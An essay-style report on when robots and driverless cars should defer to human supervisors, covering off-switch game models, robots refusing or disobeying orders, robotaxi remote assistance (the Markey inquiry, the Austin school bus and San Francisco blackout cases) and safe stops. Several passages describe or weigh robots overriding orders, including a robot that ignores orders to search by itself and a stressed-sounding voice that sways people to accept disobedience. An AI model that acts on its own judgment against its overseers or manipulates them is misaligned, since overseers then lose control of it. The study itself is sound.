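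Conformal prediction did much worse when *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) used it to detect when a robot arm was going wrong in a toy kitchen. It caught about four-fifths of the moments when a human judge thought the arm needed help, but it raised so many false alarms that its overall accuracy was only about 48%. A small model trained on labelled examples of these moments reached 89%. When the researchers rearranged the kitchen and added unfamiliar objects, both methods got worse, and conformal prediction's guarantee no longer applied. The trained model did transfer well to a set of very different simulated tasks. But a situation that nobody anticipated is likely to differ from the examples, so the home robot would have no guarantee in the situations where it most needed one.

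### Refusing an order

Authority can also shift away from the person giving the orders. *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'* (Scheutz, 2016) gives examples of orders a robot should not simply carry out. A forgetful owner tells it to wash clothes that have just come out of the washer. A distracted owner tells it to run the waste disposal unit with spoons stuck inside. Someone orders a car to reverse while a dog is asleep behind it.

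Scheutz's laboratory gave its robot a general rule under which it may decline an order if carrying it out could cause harm. Taken literally, the rule would let a robot refuse almost any order, since even a cup of tea could scald someone. The robot therefore has to judge how likely and how serious the harm is, which depends on context. Throwing a ball to a child is harmless, but throwing it out of a window may make a driver swerve. A child might also trick the robot by pretending to play catch in front of an open window and then ducking. Scheutz admits that his programs are a long way from handling such cases.

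A robot may have grounds besides harm for refusing an order. Gordon Briggs and Scheutz, in *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (2015), proposed that a robot check five things before it accepts an order: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do it now given its other goals, whether its social role obliges it to obey this person, and whether the action would violate a norm. The check on social roles would let the home robot fetch the woman's medicine for her but refuse to fetch it for a visitor.

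When a robot refuses an order to act, it does less than it was told to. On the night of the smoke, the woman tells the robot to leave her alone, so disobeying her would mean doing more. An owner whose robot wrongly refuses to run the waste disposal unit is annoyed but can press the switch herself, whereas the woman may be unable to undo the mistake if the robot wrongly takes hold of her. A maker could reasonably let a robot refuse an order to act when the evidence of harm is fairly weak, and require much stronger evidence before it overrides an order to keep away.

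People may not agree on how much disobedience they want from a robot. Scheutz and Crowell, in *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy*, tested this with a pretend mission on another planet. A person led the mission. The team had three minutes to transmit its data, and only the robot could find a spot to transmit from. One version of the robot always put orders first. If the team hadn't found a spot after two minutes, the other version would ignore orders and search for one by itself. Overall ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly, but participants disagreed about which they preferred. The experiment had only five participants, so it can't show what most people want.

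In related experiments with 35 participants, the robot warned that its battery was running low, and for some of them its voice also sounded increasingly stressed. Those who heard the stressed voice came to look more favourably on robots having their own goals and some autonomy. Scheutz and Crowell worry about this result, because the robot didn't feel stress as a person does. A company could use the same trick to make people accept a robot's disobedience when they ought to object.

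### A game about the off switch

Asking for help and refusing orders both raise the question of when a person's decision is better than the robot's. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple mathematical model. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

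The model works for any values, but made-up numbers help explain it. Suppose an act is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that switching off is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so if the robot couldn't ask, it should switch itself off. A person who never made mistakes would allow the act only when it was good, so asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

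Real operators make mistakes, and waiting for them takes time. Let e be the probability that the operator chooses wrongly and c the value lost to the delay. She now allows a good act with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Asking is therefore worth 6(1 − e) − 8e − c, or 6 − 14e − c. The second column of figures comes from the same calculation for a robot that is 95% sure the act is good.

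| What the robot does | 60% sure the act is good | 95% sure the act is good |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Asks a person who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Asks a person who errs with probability e, at a delay cost of c | 6 − 14e − c | 9.5 − 10.5e − c |

When the robot is 60% sure, asking a person is the best choice even if she is wrong 40% of the time, as long as the delay hardly matters. When it is 95% sure, acting without asking is slightly better if she is wrong 10% of the time, since acting is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 8.45. She can prevent harm in only one case in twenty, and in the other nineteen she may stop the robot from doing something useful.

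Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that if a person always chooses correctly, asking her is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could turn out well or badly. The result depends on her choice carrying information about what is good for her. If she pressed the switch at random, asking would never beat the better of the other two options. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

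They also replaced the fixed error rate with a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that the person allows the act is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the act's value to her and β measures how error-prone she is. If β is 5, she wrongly stops the +10 act about 12% of the time but wrongly allows the −20 act only about 2% of the time. For a robot that is 95% sure, asking her is worth about 8.35, still less than acting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the theory to any pattern of human error and any belief the robot might have, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

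All of this relies on the robot's estimate of how likely it is to be right. Suppose the robot estimates a 95% chance when the evidence justifies only 60%, and the operator errs 10% of the time. The robot will act without asking, which is actually worth −2, when asking would have been worth 4.6. If the 95% estimate is correct and the robot asks anyway, it loses only 0.05. With these numbers, overconfidence loses far more than unnecessary questions do, at least while asking carries only a small penalty.

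On the night of the smoke, the penalty for delay, c, grows with every minute that the connection is down, and eventually exceeds anything an operator's answer could be worth. Setting the value of switching off at 0 causes no problem in the mathematics, because the other values are measured against it, but it can suggest that a robot does no harm by standing still. In a burning house, standing still may be the worst of the three choices.

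### Obedience and incomplete models

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) applies similar reasoning to a robot that receives a series of orders. The person knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order, and the robot tries to infer her preferences from the orders so far. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that makes the best use of this information does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys. It does better unless she always gives the best order, but only by sometimes disobeying.

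The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of what people might care about. If the model leaves out something that matters to the person, the robot obeys less than it should. Suppose the home robot's model includes the woman's safety and comfort but not her privacy. When she tells it to stay out of the bathroom, the robot can't connect the order to anything in its model, so it treats the order as a mistake and goes in. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model makes the robot more obedient.

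For this reason, Milli and colleagues want robots eventually to decide when to obey, but think designers should make them err towards obedience for now. They also found that a robot using one common method of estimating preferences should follow almost any first order. If such a robot would disobey its first order, its model is probably faulty and it should defer.

Erring towards obedience is good advice when an order can wait or is easy to reverse, but it is less useful when the order is to leave a person in a room that may be on fire.

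### Knowing that something is at stake

The main objection to shifting authority is that a robot has to recognise what is morally at stake before it can know that it should ask. Malle and Scheutz put this ability first on their list of what a morally competent robot needs, so a robot that leaves the hard decisions to people still needs it. If the robot sees the woman on the floor and is sure she is doing her exercises, conformal prediction will leave only one option, and the robot will carry on cleaning. In the off-switch game, being very sure that carrying on was good would give it little reason to ask. Both methods respond only to doubts the robot already has.

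Milli and colleagues' result gives this objection some mathematical support. Their robot disobeys too much when its model omits something people care about, which it then can't take into account. A related engineering problem, which *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists as unsolved, is how a robot can detect, early enough to respond, that it has left the conditions its makers validated it for.

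A robot can also do harm by asking for clarification of an immoral order. Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams, in *Language-Capable Robots May Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019), found that such questions can lead people to see the act as more acceptable. Suppose a visitor tells the home robot to bring him the woman's purse, and the robot asks whether he means the black one or the brown one. The question implies that the robot is willing to steal. A robot using conformal prediction could easily ask such a question, because the method narrows down what the speaker meant without checking whether the order is permissible. A robot should therefore check that first, but to do so it has to recognise that taking the purse would be theft.

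Defenders of shifting authority can reply that noticing a problem takes less skill than solving it. A doctor's receptionist can't diagnose a heart attack but can learn to interrupt the doctor whenever a patient mentions chest pain. A maker could likewise program the home robot to call for help whenever it detects smoke, finds a person on the floor, or is about to hold someone who hasn't agreed. The robot wouldn't need to understand why these things matter. It would raise many false alarms, including one every time the woman did her exercises, and each would take up an operator's time. But the operator would probably learn about the exercises after a few false alarms.

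This reply works well for dangers with an obvious physical sign, such as the smoke, but less well when nothing looks wrong. Suppose the woman has become forgetful, and her nephew, whom the robot has orders to obey, asks it to bring her chequebook and a pen. She nods when the robot looks at her. A home help who had known her for years might find a reason to ring her daughter, but the robot would need to understand a good deal about families and money to do the same.

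## Can people supervise robots quickly enough and in large numbers?

A robot that calls for help whenever it detects smoke needs someone who is free to answer, can see what is happening and replies in time. The best public evidence on whether people can do this comes from robotaxis, because companies already run thousands of driverless cars and employ remote staff to respond when a car signals for guidance.

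Much of that evidence is public only because Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked for it. In February 2026 he wrote to seven American companies that run self-driving cars or trucks: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, sets out their replies, which show that all seven rely on remote assistance.

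### How long an answer takes

Images from a car take time to reach a remote worker, and the worker's answer takes time to travel back. The companies that gave Markey figures put the average delay at about 100 to 300 milliseconds each way. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad, and May Mobility's delay could reach 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

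At 25 mph, a car covers 11.2 metres a second. If signals between the car and a remote supervisor take 250 milliseconds each way, the car travels 5.6 metres between an event and the earliest possible reply. Each second the supervisor spends thinking adds another 11.2 metres.

Delay matters most when a person is steering remotely. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has identified a comparable limit for remote assistance. Companies that allow remote driving keep it very slow. Tesla's staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo has never used remote driving in its American road service, though some of its staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph. During a half-second delay, a car travels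 2.2 metres at 10 mph and less than half a metre at 2 mph.

On January 23, 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and hurried into the road between two stopped vehicles. An empty Waymo car coming the other way at 17 mph braked, hit her and stopped almost immediately. She reported minor injuries. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

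With Waymo's usual delay in the United States, the car would have travelled 2.3 metres before a reply from Michigan could reach it, even if the assistant had responded instantly. The assistant could deal only with the aftermath of the collision. This doesn't show that the software drove well, since the NTSB has not determined the cause and a cautious human might have driven more slowly past a queue of cars outside a school.

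Network delay is only part of the wait, because someone also has to pick up the request and make sense of the scene. Markey asked the companies how long a car waits before a person starts handling its request, but the figures his office published cover only transmission time.

Companies try to make this wait harmless. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that if nobody answered, an Aurora truck would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Motional told Markey in a letter that its cars usually ask for help when they are stationary or moving very slowly. These designs depend on the vehicle being able to stop safely by itself.

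The evidence on speed supports the argument for robot autonomy less than it might seem to. Designers can settle many split-second decisions in advance, as they do with airbags. Waymo's engineers had decided that the car should brake for a child long before it reached Santa Monica, and braking for a child doesn't require weighing one duty against another. An operator who takes ten seconds to reply can still deal with a stranger at the door. Delay rules people out only when a decision is urgent and nobody has settled it beforehand, such as which of two people a car should steer away from.

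### How many robots one person can look after

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time as of February 17, 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one assistant for every 43 cars. This ratio overstates the load because it includes cars that are charging or in the workshop. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) estimates that perhaps a third or more of a fleet is out of service at any time. If a third of Waymo's cars were off the road, each assistant would cover about 29.

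Roboticists call the number of robots that one person can run at once the fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), proposed a formula for it:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot does useful work after someone gives it an instruction. Interaction time is how long the person needs to give it the next instruction. If a robot works for ten minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, its fan-out is 600 ÷ 30, or 20. An ordinary car has a fan-out of about 1, because someone has to steer it nearly all the time it moves. A factory robot that takes a day to set up and then runs for months has a very high fan-out.

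Interaction time in the formula is not fixed, but grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: choosing which robot to attend to, understanding its situation, deciding what to do, and giving the command. Choosing takes longer with more robots, and understanding a robot's situation takes longer when the robots are in very different ones. In tests with simulated robots, users also often redirected a robot sooner than necessary because they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust it to find a way out.

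The formula also leaves out the time that a robot spends waiting for attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added it:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before it performs unacceptably. If robots never have to wait for attention, the number one person can manage is the neglect time divided by the time each interaction takes, plus 1 for the robot the operator is dealing with. With ten minutes of neglect time and 30 seconds of interaction, that is 21 robots. If robots wait 30 seconds on average, the wait is added to the interaction time and the limit falls to 11.

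Cummings and Mitchell tested this with people who each supervised four simulated military drones. Accounting for waiting time cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67%. Most of the waiting occurred because operators hadn't noticed that a drone needed them, though queues also contributed. Even when the drones were highly automated and needed people only for exceptions, capacity fell by 36%. Robotaxis should lose less time this way because the car sends a request, so the remote assistant doesn't have to spot the problem.

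*Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help single robots needed while they learned tasks such as handling a test tube. One operator looking after ten of them would be busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task. These figures are averages, so several robots might still need help at the same moment.

To see how a queue forms, suppose in round numbers that all 3,000 Waymo cars are on the road and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. One assistant can handle 120 requests an hour, so each hour 70 assistants can handle 8,400, or 2.8 per car. The table shows what happens if the cars send requests more or less often than that, with requests evenly spaced.

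| Illustration: requests per car each hour | Total requests each hour | Share of capacity | Unanswered after one hour | Wait for a car that asks then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,000 | 71% | 0 | None |
| 3 | 9,000 | 107% | 600 | About 4 minutes |
| 4 | 12,000 | 143% | 3,600 | About 26 minutes |

Once the staff are fully occupied, a modest increase in requests produces a very long wait. Even the first row may be optimistic, because real requests bunch together. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time.

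On an ordinary day, Waymo probably stays well within these limits. Its cars give over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for each hour an assistant is on duty. If every ride produced one 30-second request, the assistants would be busy 28% of the time. The Swedish site etn.se, in *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp*, reports that a typical interaction takes only a few seconds and that the car has usually solved its problem before the assistant answers. A ratio of 43 cars per person is therefore not absurd in itself.

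Larger fleets may need fewer supervisors per car. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, studied automated cars merging among human drivers. They found that if the automated cars cooperate, the number of supervisors needed per car falls as more of these cars join the traffic. This is encouraging for a routine manoeuvre, but it doesn't cover an event in which hundreds of cars need help at once.

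### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may also send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and then wait for the answer.

According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, some traffic lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests from the cars rose far above normal and the assistants fell behind. Some cars waited for replies at junctions where the lights were out, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or send them back to their depots.

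Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a stop from which a car can't proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo adds that not all of the stops involved traffic lights, since heavy traffic and other drivers also held cars up.

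The staff may have been able to handle the day's total number of requests. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Even if every crossing had needed a 30-second check, 70 assistants could have handled them all in 50 minutes. Waymo hasn't said how many people were on duty, and they also had the rest of the fleet to help. Still, this estimate suggests that the queue formed because so many requests came at once, as the company's description of a "concentrated spike" implies.

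Waymo responded by having its cars request confirmation less often, rather than by arranging for more people to be on call. It said it had introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and was now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests when crossing junctions where the traffic lights are out. It has also set up an internal alert for surges in requests about traffic lights.

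This may well be the right decision. If the cars were already crossing dark junctions safely and the assistants nearly always said yes, the checks took time and prevented little. But such checks can still be worth having if a rare no prevents a serious crash. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how often an assistant's answer changed what the car did. Markey also asked for this figure, but neither Aurora nor May Mobility supplied it.

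Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study, drew the opposite lesson from Waymo. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test for either approach, since it might cut the cars' connections and damage roads in ways the software had never encountered.

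Better sorting of requests would help a little. *FleetAgent* (2026) describes software that identifies which vehicles in a fleet are likely to need an operator's attention and briefly explains their situations. Operators could then help a car blocking a fire engine before one waiting at an empty junction, which would reduce the harm caused by delays even though the queue would be no shorter.

### Paying attention to a machine that rarely needs help

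In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described problems she called the "ironies of automation". Engineers automate a job partly because people are unreliable, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator otherwise watches for failures that almost never happen, which people can do well only for short periods. When the operator has to take over, it is in the most difficult moments, and the operator is out of practice because the machine does the ordinary work.

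The Uber safety driver in Tempe had this kind of job. Cummings and Mitchell note that people lose track of a situation when they are overloaded or have so little to do that they get bored or complacent. An operator in that state may take seconds to minutes to notice a problem. Patel and Pinciroli (2019), in *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, add that an operator may disengage because she doesn't trust the robots or the other operators. They ran a study with 28 operators and eight real robots, partly because little research covers teams who share responsibility for several machines.

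Waymo's remote assistants answer requests instead of keeping constant watch, so boredom is less likely to make them miss one. But they haven't seen what happened before each request. A safety driver who has been paying attention knows that a bus pulled up ten seconds ago and that children are waiting on the pavement. A remote assistant has to work this out from pictures on a screen, and may have been dealing with a car in another city a moment earlier.

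The questions may also get harder as the software improves. Motional says in its letter that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. Its cars have since become better at changing lanes and getting around obstacles, and the share is now about 6%. Motional doesn't describe the other 94% in detail, but says that assistants handle unusual or ambiguous situations. This fits Bainbridge's account, in which engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to people.

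Research on operators handling several requests at once is fairly encouraging. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested ways of remotely guiding automated cars past road works. Participants could handle several requests in parallel, within limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one, perhaps because one gave them too little to do. But they were alert and rested, and real operators working overnight may not be.

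Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week. The company trains them to manage fatigue, gives them breaks away from their desks and lets them report tiredness without punishment. May Mobility's letter describes shifts of under eight hours with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Both companies restrict phones and other distractions. Neither company says in its letter whether staff make more mistakes late in a shift, though both measure staff performance and could find out.

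### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so the law required approaching drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming towards the bus was the first to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car went past while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and there was no crash.

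The NTSB hasn't explained why the assistant got it wrong in daylight and clear weather. Markey's office asks whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether the pictures arrived late. Neither explanation looks likely. Waymo lets its overseas staff work with local licences, but this assistant was in Michigan, and a delay of a fraction of a second matters very little when the bus is standing still with its lights flashing.

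All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. In Austin it didn't, and there is reason to expect this to happen again, because a car that asks for help only when it is unsure has little basis for rejecting the answer. Robots that use conformal prediction to decide when to ask have the same weakness.

A company could reduce the risk by considering how much harm each kind of mistake could do. If an assistant wrongly says that a bus has its signals on, the car waits for a minute, but if the assistant misses signals that are on, the car may hit a child. Waymo could therefore require a second assistant to agree before a car passes anything that its software flags as a possible loading school bus. That would double the work for one type of request, which seems manageable on an ordinary morning.

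Waymo's software has also broken this law without human help, so the Austin case doesn't show that the software should have decided alone. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes the company's explanation to regulators. Engineers had designed the cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. That rule and the rule to stop for school buses were each sensible, but together they sent cars past children, because a car that had correctly stopped could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

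Waymo changed the software by November 17, 2025, and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, but the violations continued. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the Austin school district had counted 20 by December 1, and Atlanta's public schools knew of six. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports another case in Austin on March 25, 2026.

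In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the fix had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had declared the fix complete. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its cars behave near school buses and had received no citations since March. The NTSB is investigating separately, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

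The Austin cases show that adding a person to a decision can make it worse, even when the person has time to look and the question has a plain yes-or-no answer. They can't show whether people or software make more of these mistakes. Nobody outside Waymo knows how often an assistant has told a car to wait when it would otherwise have driven past a bus, because those successes leave no citation or video.

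### What companies gain by asking less

Every company that Markey wrote to refused to reveal how often its vehicles need help. Tesla called this information a trade secret. Cummings suggests in Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* that the companies refused because the figures would show how far the cars are from being truly autonomous.

Companies also have a legitimate reason to be reluctant to disclose these numbers, since May Mobility told Markey that companies count the interactions in different ways and the numbers could mislead. A cautious company whose cars request help at even slight uncertainty would look worse than a reckless one whose cars never do. A regulator that published only the number of requests would encourage companies to suppress them. It would learn more from how long cars wait for an answer and how often the answer changes what they do.

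Cost, like publicity, discourages companies from keeping operators free for emergencies. In interviews for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), an expert said that remote operation is profitable only if operators fill their waiting time with other tasks, such as monitoring the fleet. But a busy operator takes longer to respond in an emergency. Keeping staff occupied saves a company money every day, while the slower responses cause serious trouble only on the rare day when hundreds of cars request help at once.

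Companies can also resist limits that would cost them business. In November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop running near its schools while buses were loading and unloading, until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. A district spokesman told CBS News that Waymo refused. The company pointed to its safety record, saying its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That record is relevant to whether Waymo should operate at all, but pausing near schools for a few hours a day would have given up only a small part of the safety benefit.

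Some politicians want to take these choices away from the companies. A bill before the council of Washington, DC, would let the city's taxi regulator set a ratio of remote operators to vehicles and limit operators' hours. Rogers reports that the bill would also cap each company at 200 vehicles and that, even if it passed soon, paid rides would be unlikely to start before 2028. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Markey is working on federal legislation.

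A fixed ratio of supervisors to cars would prevent the thinnest staffing, but it is crude because it ignores how often cars need help. Forty cars that each request help once a day need less attention than four that request it every few minutes. A limit on waiting times, tested with a simulated blackout, would more directly address whether supervisors can respond quickly enough.

### Supervising robots in homes

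Home humanoids need much more human help than robotaxis. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that 1X's NEO can do only the most basic tasks by itself. When an owner schedules help with a harder task, a 1X employee at the company's California headquarters operates the robot and can do nothing else until the session ends.

Tau Robotics, which sells robot cleaning in San Francisco for $30 an hour, relies more on software. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes technicians in virtual-reality goggles who supervise the software remotely and step in when a robot gets stuck. People still make most of the decisions about where to vacuum. The technicians also watch for people getting too close, and if something goes wrong, they can trigger a safety mode that makes the robot lie down on the floor.

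Tau charges $30 an hour, so it would want fewer technicians. The company plans to carry out 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. If each took two hours and needed a technician throughout, Tau would have to employ 50 people for 40 hours a week. The $30 an hour would have to cover their pay as well as the robots, which cost $50,000 each to make. The business would be far easier to sustain with one technician for every ten robots.

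Supervision also reduces residents' privacy. A remote worker who operates 1X's NEO sees through its cameras and hears through its microphones. The robot's ears light up blue while someone is connected, and the owner can end a session at any time. Tau's robots record video that the company uses to train its software. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that the cameras could pick up things like receipts and bills.

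Closer supervision mostly costs money on the road, but in a home it also means that a stranger sees more of someone's life. The elderly woman might accept an operator who looks in for an hour while the robot cleans the kitchen, but not one who watches her bedroom all night. A robot that sends pictures only when it detects danger would be a good compromise, though she would then rely on its software to recognise the danger before any person could see it.

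Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, expects to phase out technicians around 2028 or 2029, when the robots can manage by themselves. The 1X chief executive, Bernt Børnich, also treats remote operation as temporary and wants to use data from early customers to make NEO fully autonomous. Goldberg thinks useful home robots are about ten years away. If he is right, the companies will either have to pay supervisors for much longer than they plan to or remove them too early.

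Overnight emergency cover would need far fewer people than cleaning does, but most of them would have to be idle at any given time. Suppose that 1,000 home robots each need a person once a month, during an eight-hour night, and that calls take ten minutes on average. One operator would then get about 33 calls a night and be busy 69% of the time. If calls come at random, a standard call-centre formula (Erlang C) gives a 69% chance that a caller has to wait. With three operators, that chance falls to about 4%, but each operator is idle for more than three-quarters of the night.

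Most managers would see those idle hours as waste and be tempted to give the operators other work or cut the team to two. The idle operators would also face Bainbridge's problem, since they would have to make a serious decision at four in the morning after hours of boredom. And the formula assumes that the robots' emergencies are independent. If a power cut made all 1,000 robots call at once, three operators would need more than two days to answer them.

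## Is it safe for a robot to stop and wait?

When a robot calls for help and nobody answers, most makers have it stop and wait. Every way of keeping a person in control relies on this fallback at some point, because operators are sometimes busy and connections sometimes drop. If stopping is safe, a slow answer does little more than delay the robot's work, but otherwise someone may get hurt while it waits.

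### How a safe stop works

A driverless car begins a safe stop when its software detects that the car can't carry on. A sensor may have failed, or the car may have run into fog when it's approved only for clear weather. If the car can still see and steer, it can leave the traffic lanes before stopping. Otherwise it may have to brake where it is.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses these cars, adopted new rules in April 2026. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to describe how a car would come to a controlled stop after a dangerous failure and, where practicable, move a safe distance from the traffic lanes. They must also explain what the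 car would do if it lost its link to remote staff.

The definition treats safety as avoiding crashes. A stationary car is unlikely to run anyone over, and other drivers can usually go round it. Factory engineers reason similarly about a mechanical arm behind a fence, which can't hit anyone once its motors are off. Both arguments depend on a machine doing little harm by keeping still, which is true if it is stable without power, isn't in anyone's way, and isn't doing something that a person needs it to continue.

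### Stopped cars and emergency crews

On July 8, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. The agency had documented cars that drove straight into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

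Morrison called the problem a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for unsafe behaviour by a system in which nothing has broken. A car that stops in front of an ambulance may have working brakes and cameras, and may have reached a minimal risk condition. The risk of a crash is low, but the stop delays the patient's care. Morrison gave no count of incidents and did not separate cars that stopped as a precaution from cars that failed to notice the emergency, so the letter can't show how often precautionary stops cause this problem.

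If emergency scenes are an ordinary part of driving, designers can plan for them. The letter therefore supports better rules and testing more than it supports letting cars improvise. But scenes differ. One firefighter may need a car to reverse onto the pavement, while another may need it to stay where it is because a hose runs under it. California leaves this decision to the people at the scene.

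Since July 1, 2026, companies that apply to deploy lighter driverless vehicles in California have had to certify that remote staff will answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds. An official near the vehicle must be able to reach them just as quickly through a voice link. The staff must know what is happening around the vehicle and be able to immobilise it, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs.

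Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area. According to the California DMV's announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars already inside must leave, and a company whose cars don't comply may face restrictions or have its permit suspended. The company has two minutes to send the order to its fleet, but that limit doesn't cover the time the cars take to leave, which could be much longer if the street is full of fire engines.

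Outsiders may eventually be able to check how much trouble stopped cars cause. A January 2026 draft of the California DMV's testing rules would require companies to report each month on cars that got stuck, including how long each car stood in the road, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether it had stopped on rail tracks.

Texas requires less. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the state's new rules to robotaxis that blocked emergency crews. According to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, companies that run automated vehicles commercially have needed state authorisation since May 28, 2026. They must file a plan for dealing with emergency crews. FOX 4's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026) reports that their vehicles must also be able to reach a minimal risk condition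 if the driving system fails.

Texas DMV's information sheet for police, *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), lists no time limit for answering a call and no power to clear an area. According to the sheet, the department can act against a company only if a vehicle operates in a way that could cause serious bodily injury. A car that drives at pedestrians clearly meets that test, but one stopped in front of an ambulance meets it only if officials count the injuries that a delay could cause.

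### A car that should have stayed where it was

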